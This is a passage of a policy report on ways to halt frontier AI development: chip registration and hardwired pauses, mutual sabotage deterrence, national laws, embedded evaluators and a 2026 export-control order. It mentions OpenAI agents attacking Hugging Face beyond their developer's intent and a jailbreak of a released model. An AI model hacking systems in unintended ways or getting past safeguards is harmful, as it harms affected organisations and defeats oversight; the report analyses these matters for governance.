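Existing chips would remain a problem for some years. Governments would register them and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Fithian expects registration to go well because chips are expensive and generate many sales and tax records. A business that hides a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities also loses the tax savings from declaring it. But the tools for checking what a chip is doing are still in development, and Fithian expects them to take some time to become reliable.

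### Models that already exist

Ending training doesn't stop a company from connecting an existing model to the real world. Even if OpenAI never trained another model, it could still give Astra a bank account and let it run unsupervised for a month.

The MIRI draft would mostly permit connecting a model to the real world. It defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, and giving a model a password doesn't adjust them. Countries would promise not to deploy superintelligence, but inspectors would allow older models to run.

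Scher and colleagues knew about this gap. They wanted governments to act before anyone had trained a dangerous model. They wrote that if someone already had, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive means. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same point and adds that controls on training would then matter less. Since the draft appeared, AI agents have attacked the company Hugging Face in ways their developer hadn't intended. A model that needs controls on inference may therefore already exist, and the draft would let its owner keep using it.

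*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one of the more invasive methods, in which software would scan every request, tool use and output on monitored chips for banned AI research. It could presumably look for dangerous uses of effectors too. But inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips to be confident. The draft's limit of 16 H100s is much too high for this purpose. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 600 billion parameters at one byte each, so someone could run a large open-weight model on chips they never had to declare.

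The hardwired pause can do more here, but only if governments choose the stricter version. An ordinary inference-only chip would run both dangerous and safe models. Holliday says manufacturers could also limit the chips to approved models that have passed safety standards. A chip with one model built in enforces this physically, since its owner can't load another. A company with an unapproved model could then run it only on old chips, so the protection would be weakest at the start and improve as those chips left service.

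Even then, approval covers the model, not what its users connect it to. The owner of an approved model could give it internet access or a laboratory robot as easily as before. Whoever approves a model would therefore have to assume that somebody will connect it to every effector it can use. Mistakes would also be expensive to correct because, as ETN notes, repairing a built-in model requires making a new chip.

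### Hidden chips

The obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips secret. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days. But if training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips four months, 1,000 chips of the same kind would take 33 years.

A government that only wants to stop anyone from going beyond today's frontier can thus ignore a stockpile that would easily exceed MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but they aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Enforcing their limit would require inspectors to find stockpiles of about the size where detection becomes doubtful. They propose surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers to improve the odds.

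Fithian is less worried because he is considering the larger job, for which a cheat would have to take over a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that cheating could become easier to hide as training methods become more efficient.

Declared chips can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track new chips as factories made them, so countries could keep adding to their stock during the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that starts six months behind and secretly resumes development needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumes two years in. The leader then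 has less time to respond, so deterring the other country takes more monitoring.

With the costs Gan assumes, both countries have reason to stay in the agreement until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates. The general finding that lower monitoring costs give both countries reason to stay longer is more convincing than the dates, and it favours the hardwired pause, which would shrink the stock of chips that can train AI models.

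Retiring those chips should also make the end of the pause less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left idle under an agreement could lead to extremely fast development once the agreement ended.

### What people would give up

Under both schemes, people would keep the AI they already use but lose the better models that developers would otherwise have built, along with any medicines or inventions those models would have produced. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing such benefits and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would allow exceptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving cars. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable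 chips for declared work in the open.

When critics object that a hardwired pause would slow AI down, the people who proposed it reply in Mint that slowing AI down is the point. That is a fair answer to someone who hasn't understood the proposal, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks faster progress is worth the risk. Scher and colleagues address that view more directly, arguing that no government would accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology, so governments should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid that risk from AI. Their argument is strong if the chance is near 10%, but much weaker for someone who thinks it is thousands of times smaller.

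Researchers also disagree about how long the halt should last. Some want a short pause because they hope that AI systems will soon be able to do alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an early system may be too weak to solve the alignment problem and one capable of solving it may already be dangerous. They would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early if the problem turns out to be easy.

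### Power over the chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to centralise AI hardware and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They would limit these powers to narrow purposes and put them under several countries' control.

This reply depends heavily on superintelligence being close. If it is 50 years away, governments would hold the new powers for decades before the danger arrived.

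Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Shared control would therefore let either country block a stricter limit it found inconvenient.

The hardwired pause would give an advantage to companies whose models were already on the market, because no newcomer could train a better one for ten years. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented them from exploiting their position. Making chips run only approved models would do the most to prevent a dangerous connection, but it would also give the controller the most power. The body that approved the models would decide which AI systems most of the world could use.

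### Bringing in the United States and China

Both proposals need the two leading countries, the United States and China, to take part. If only the United States paused, China would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both paused but did nothing about other countries, the pause might last a couple of years before another country reached the frontier. They think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

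Taiwan would complicate an agreement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it allows international inspections.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently wants an agreement like this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that politics is the only real barrier, and proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but is less optimistic, and counts the international part among the hardest questions. Holliday also thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of his plan, but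 says it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple important infrastructure.

The hardwired pause assumes that each country would like to pause if it could confirm that the other had done so, but not that the two trust each other. This partly answers Dasdan's argument that repeated dealings won't keep AI developers honest. Monitoring would let each country see what the other was doing, and a country that cheated on a ten-year agreement would have plenty to lose. But both governments would also need patience, and Eichengreen and colleagues admit that the governments may not have enough.

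The plan is much less useful if one of the two superpowers openly refuses to pause. Fithian thinks the suppliers of machines and materials could slow that country down a lot by refusing to sell to it, but he also thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

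## The view that rivals can deter it by threat

In this view, a superpower that refuses to pause may still stop if its rivals threaten it. Each state warns that it will wreck any AI project that could let the other dominate it, and both hold back because they expect that going ahead would lose them the project or start a war. They don't need to trust each other or sign an agreement.

### Accept, agree or threaten

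In 2022 the researcher Haydn Belfield described a situation he called the *rival AI deployment problem*, in which a state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years and fears that this would threaten its interests. Belfield counts any use that affects the world as deployment, including releasing a system from a closed environment, so the problem covers connecting a finished model to the real world. He also counts starting a training run that will probably produce such a model.

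The state could accept the deployment, though Belfield doesn't expect a leading power to be so calm about advanced AI. Great powers have occasionally accepted major setbacks without going to war. The Soviet Union ended without fighting a major war to survive, and the United States didn't attack it in the 1940s to keep it from getting the bomb. But Belfield cites Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 historical challenges to a dominant power ended in war.

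The two states could instead agree that nobody would deploy a system until its developers could prove it was aligned, and settle in advance what it would be used for. Belfield thinks they could easily agree on curing cancer, but less easily on research in fundamental physics, which might produce new weapons. Each would also have to check on the other, and he isn't sure they could do this well enough.

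A state's remaining response is to coerce its rival with sanctions, secret sabotage or the threat of a military strike. Iran has faced all three over its nuclear programme. Sanctions helped bring it to a deal, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israel threatened to attack. Belfield expects sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined rival at best, and a state whose sabotage fails may feel it has to escalate. He therefore considers an agreement the least bad option, with very careful threats held in reserve to bring a reluctant rival back to negotiations.

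### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang rely much more on threats. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build a superintelligence that could disarm it. If both sides expect sabotage, neither can count on finishing, so neither has much reason to try. They call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

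The threats escalate in steps. A state starts by spying on its rival's projects, then covertly sabotages them, for example by interfering with a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps lets a state show that it is serious while its rival can still back down.

For deterrence to work, each side must be able to see the other's project and damage it, and must know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first two conditions hold today. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They propose an *intelligence recursion* as the trigger, in which a huge fleet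 of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers.

A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, while MAIM depends on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it is finished. This partly answers Ash's worry that a country that holds back would have nothing to retaliate with, because a state can cut the power to another country's data centre without having a superintelligence of its own.

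### Using force to uphold a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a different argument in TIME magazine in 2023 for attacking data centres. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to shut down all large groups of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power used in training, lowering the limit over time, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large group of chips, the others should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike and should fear a war less than the violation. Yudkowsky later said he meant this to apply even to a nuclear power, but that he wasn't proposing nuclear strikes.

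Under Yudkowsky's plan, many countries would publicly accept a limit by treaty, obey it and use force only when somebody broke it. Under MAIM without a treaty, each state decides when a rival's project has become intolerable, and the state deciding may be running a similar project. A country that never signed the treaty might not care about the distinction, since it didn't consent to the limit either. But it would at least know what the limit was and that it applied to everyone.

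A treaty can also set the limit much earlier. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends threatening states over chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor, instead of waiting until AI systems can do research on their own.

### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear strike, so a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI systems did a third of a company's research this year and half of it next year, a rival would find it hard to decide when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a process have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do crucial work in building AI.

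MIRI adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, and that developers can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools, so a permitted project could turn into a forbidden one very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

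They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is good evidence that a vague threat can deter an obvious act, but much weaker evidence that it can deter one that looks like ordinary software development.

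AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would also struggle to track each other's progress reliably. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail than to stopping a dangerous project.

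### Whether sabotage would work

Even a successful attack might only slow a project down. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart from a saved version if somebody corrupts it. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a four-month training run and the rest kept working normally, the run would take about two weeks longer. Destroying the power supply could delay it much longer, but a developer with several sites could move the work.

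In the war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful even if it only slowed a reckless rival and made that rival spend money on protection.

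A state could protect its AI projects by spreading chips over many sites or putting them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take a lot of time and effort, and would reveal the state's intentions while its rivals could still respond. They want states to agree not to protect projects this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI projects open to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if this fails and projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left is a missile, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable.

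RAND researchers propose nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Rivals have less reason to attack a data centre that can survive, but its owner then has less reason to stop building a dangerous AI. Resilience therefore makes more sense if the main worry is war rather than the AI itself.

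### Moving first

An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails if the first state to get advanced AI wins everything. Each side would then rush to deploy an unfinished system that it knows may be unsafe, to keep the other from deploying first. The essay calls this the "suicide region".

This is a better argument against threats of retaliation than against MAIM, which is meant to stop both states before either has a system to release. But MAIM could create a similar problem near the end of a project. A state that expects an attack next week has a reason to connect its system today, copy it to other sites or use it to defend itself. Its rival can foresee this, and so has a reason to attack sooner.

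Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to premature attacks. They say the race itself creates this danger, and that warnings, inspections and a ladder of responses that all sides understand would reduce it. That defence is fair if the alternative is a race in which states would attack each other anyway. But if leaders would otherwise have paid little attention to superintelligence, teaching them to treat building it as an act of war could create the danger.

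### The risk of war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: the United States might lose it, it might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of the winning system. War could come from a misjudgement, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win. One side might also not know that a secret cyberattack had weakened it. Leaders might be quicker to launch in a crisis if they feared that AI could find their submarines or stop their missiles, even if they were mistaken.

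Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

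A country that threatens to attack can itself be deterred by a bigger threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right about who is to blame, a government deciding how to respond to a missile may disagree.

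The threat may also not be needed yet. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that talk of a race could push it into one. An American threat to destroy Chinese data centres might have the same effect.

### Shared control of the chips

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would give many states the power to stop a project without bombing it. An international body would gather most of the chips for advanced AI into a few monitored sites, and member states would hold remote off-switches. A vote by perhaps 30% of the members could shut a site down. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could still destroy one as a last resort without killing many people.

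Inspectors would also monitor everything the AI systems exchanged with the outside world, which MAIM alone wouldn't require. This matters because two states with equally capable models could still compete by giving those models control of more of their industry and armed forces. The plan would restrain that competition directly, but only if the United States and China gave up control of their most valuable chips. Governments willing to do that would already have accepted most of what the threats were meant to achieve.

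### Finished models and private companies

A frontier training run lasts for months, which gives a rival time to notice it, issue a warning and escalate, but connecting a finished model may take a few minutes.

| Response | Against a large training project | Against connecting a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Can follow progress over months | Has to discover the plan before somebody issues a password |
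| Covert sabotage | Can delay the run | Has to reach every working copy |
| Attack on a data centre | Can destroy the chips doing the training | Fails if the developer runs a copy elsewhere |
| Wider punishment | Can come before the model exists | Probably comes after the connection |

An intelligence recursion, in which a developer connects finished models to its own computers and lets them do research, is easier to deter than other kinds of connection. It needs a great many chips for a long time, so a rival might detect and interrupt it. The same threat would do little to deter someone from connecting a model that needs only a few chips, a bank account and internet access.

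A state could still threaten to retaliate if a rival's AI attacked it. That might deter a government from ordering an obvious attack, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that an AI could imitate another country's methods, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. The threat doesn't work well against accidents either. OpenAI didn't decide to have its agents attack Hugging Face, so a threat could only have made the company more careful beforehand.

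Companies are also harder to threaten than the two-state version of MAIM suggests. A company's owners might well fear losing data centres worth billions, but a missile strike on one in Texas would be an attack on the United States. Sanctions are safer, and Belfield points out that the US government could order American cloud providers to refuse service to a particular company. Three of those providers had at least 60% of the world market when he wrote. However, a frontier developer with its own data centres could keep operating without them.

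A foreign government would therefore probably threaten the company's government and expect it to restrain the company. MIRI warns that the company's government might let its companies continue because it fears losing the lead if it intervenes. Even a government that took the threat seriously would need the legal power to make a company disconnect its model, and enough access to know whether the company had done so.

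## The view that governments can stop their own companies

A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over a rival state. It can demand documents, send in inspectors, impose fines or order the company to switch a model off, and none of this risks a war. Supporters of national law think it could achieve a lot, because the most likely defector today is a company. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on models from three American developers, so one government could control most of the supply.

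A law would also bind companies that don't want to hold back. Amodei has welcomed his industry's voluntary commitments, but he argues that a single company breaking them is enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. This is the unilateralist's curse again. If six companies each had a 10% chance of breaking such a promise in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did would be about 47%. An enforced law would make each company less likely to break its promise.

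### What each power can reach

After training a model, a developer often uses it inside the company, which is called *internal deployment*, and may later release it. Release is the easiest of these steps to regulate because it happens in public. But internal deployment matters at least as much here, because a developer can connect the model to the company's computers, research and bank accounts before any customer knows it exists.

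| Power | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Predicts the danger before the model exists | Can come before staff start using the model | Can come before customers get it |
| Outside testing | Can test unfinished versions | Works if the law requires it this early | Works well, since the model is finished |
| Embedded evaluators | Can watch the process | Can see what the company connects the model to | Can check that the promised safeguards are in place |
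| Incident reporting | Only after something goes wrong | Only after something goes wrong | Only after something goes wrong |
| Waiting period | Keeps a new model from helping to build the next one | Forbids that one use | Has no direct effect |
| Blocking power | Can forbid a training run | Can forbid use inside the company | Can forbid or reverse a release |

Officials can learn from tests and reports that something is wrong, but they also need the authority to act. Even with that authority, they can't forbid anything before a model's release if they learn nothing about the model until then.

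### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and what he calls pacing the frontier. The law would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier.

Under the first principle, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly. They could show the most sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators. thezvi supports this but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and a separate policy that it actually uses.

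The second principle matters most for connection. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and hacking, and for the risk that people lose control of them. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary on the plan, notes that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process. The testers would also attack the company's security to see whether somebody could steal the model.

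The speed limit is meant to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. After a company finished a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. In this report's terms, the rule forbids one connection, between a new model and the developer's own research.

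If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, even if training takes no time. With a 60-day wait there can be about six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. So the limit would hardly slow a company that makes a big advance every six months, but it would slow one whose models had begun to build their successors every week. A company might get around it by taking many steps, each too small to count as significant, so the agency would have to measure progress over several models.

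The fifth principle would let an agency set capability thresholds and the protection required at each one. The agency could then block any model that crossed a threshold without that protection, even if the model posed no immediate danger. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities but prefers blocking models.

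Scher and colleagues made the opposite choice because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Their objection is serious when a government is deciding whether to block a training run before it starts. It is weaker for decisions about internal use and release, because by then there is a model to test.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every rule. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to be careful about what it connects, but much less if the harm might cost more than the company could pay.

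Some people think these principles are much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A ban would stop companies from building such a model, while Amodei's law would let them build it once officials accepted the safeguards.

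Others suspect Anthropic of writing rules to hold back its competitors. The company circulated a draft bill in Congress that defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A critic quoted by Hot Air puts the real frontier at around 10^27, so the draft would have covered models trained with a hundredth of the computation used at the frontier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi complained that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it might have been no better than passing nothing. He also relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that it seemed to make it enormously hard for the government to block a model. Amodei asks for more in his essay than the draft contained, and legislators could reasonably hold him to the essay.

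### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company. Amodei proposed them in September, with the research organisation METR as an example. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of the company's risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

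This approach is based on banking, where supervisors from the regulator work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. This could be very useful for internal deployment. A test of a finished model can't reveal that an engineer has just given it a password, but someone with access to the company's logs might notice.

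Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for a law, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. thezvi says neither has quite kept the promise. The companies let evaluators in, but they have trade secrets to protect and have not given them the full access of an employee. This may be hard to avoid while evaluators are there by invitation, unlike bank supervisors, who can inspect a bank's books without its permission.

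Hot Air also doubts the evaluators' independence, because few people outside the companies understand the technology and many of those who do belong to the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. This concern is fair for private evaluators whom a company chooses. Amodei would allow governments to supply the evaluators directly or license private ones, and a law could stop companies from choosing or paying their own. Even an independent evaluator can only report a dangerous connection, so somebody else must be able to end it quickly.

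### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a statement with two principles of their own. They want to limit how much smarter than people an AI may become, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. They also want a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly ask whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

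They propose to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text about as well as a guess among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and will publish its own results over time.

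OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator could deal with this by prescribing one method. It would be harder to use perplexity to predict what a model might do once connected, because a model's perplexity stays the same when a developer gives it internet access, better tools or a bank account.

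Altman and Brockman want common standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. But UA.News points out that their statement leaves out what governments would do and what would happen to a company that broke the standards. Without a penalty, the careful company would still fall behind, whereas Amodei's plan at least gives somebody the job of stopping the others.

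### The laws in force

The European Union has the strongest general powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

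These powers cover American companies that sell in Europe, but only for models on the European market. They generally don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. A developer in California could connect an unreleased model to its own research, and the Commission would have little legal power over that use.

American states have mostly required disclosure from AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. They must also send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the law covers that use, but only through reporting. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

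New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires safety plans and incident reports. Both states' laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In October, California also passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified, sympathetic auditor.

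State officials will therefore learn more about dangerous systems than they used to, but they have little power to prevent a connection. An incident report may arrive days after an agent has broken into something. The report is still useful when the damage is limited and the company would otherwise have kept quiet.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump described the accord as corporate "self-policing".

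Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise is about effectors. Because it covers training as well as release, it is broader than a rule that begins when a product goes on sale.

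The Accord's audit commitment is also much easier to satisfy. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore decide what to have audited. An outside auditor may visit a few times a year, while an embedded evaluator would be there when somebody issued the password. The signatories said only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

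On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
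| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The four dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But missing one carries no penalty, and a company could meet them all and still connect whatever it liked.

Agreements between companies also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help, including an exemption from that law. A statute would avoid most of this risk, because companies can obey it without agreeing anything with each other.

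### The export control order of June 2026

The American government has already used a law to get an AI model switched off. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards that made it suitable for the general public. Anthropic removed some of these from Mythos, which it released to a smaller group of customers. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities had already alarmed security experts.

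The next day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He thought Trump's voluntary scheme should have gone further.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which normally requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreigners. The order barred every foreign national from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could have kept their access, but the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models remained available.

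The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm warned customers that the order could cover autonomous agents and internal tools that automatically passed requests to the models. For example, a company in Ohio might break the law if its sales software sent a foreign employee's question to Fable.

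The government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports for CNN that Amazon, a "trusted partner" of the government, had found the jailbreak.

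Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way to break them. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

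In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

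### How far such an order reaches

The June order is strong evidence that a government can halt a release within hours when the developer obeys the law and runs the model on servers it controls. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day. This counts against the claim that nobody can stop a company once it has a valuable product. The order would have achieved far less against an open-weight model.

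The order still came three days after the release. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and any of them could have connected it to something in that time. The American government had also taken part in testing before the launch. Either the tests missed what Amazon later found, or officials had no settled rule for when a result was bad enough to block the release. Amodei's second principle would help officials decide, but no law can guarantee that testers find every jailbreak in time.

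The request about GPT-5.6 came before release, when a block would do the most good. But it was only a request, and a company less dependent on the government's goodwill might have refused.

It is hard to judge whether the June order was justified, because most of the public evidence came from the company it restrained. Officials can't always wait for proof when the possible harm is enormous. A good law might let them stop a model for a few days on weak evidence, then require written reasons and an independent review. The June order took effect quickly, but no written reasons or independent review followed.

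Export control law was a strange tool for this because the rule was based on nationality, and an American can connect a model just as dangerously as a foreigner can. Representative Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had turned to it "awkwardly", according to Mandiner. His own bill would make companies report incidents and set up a formal response, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

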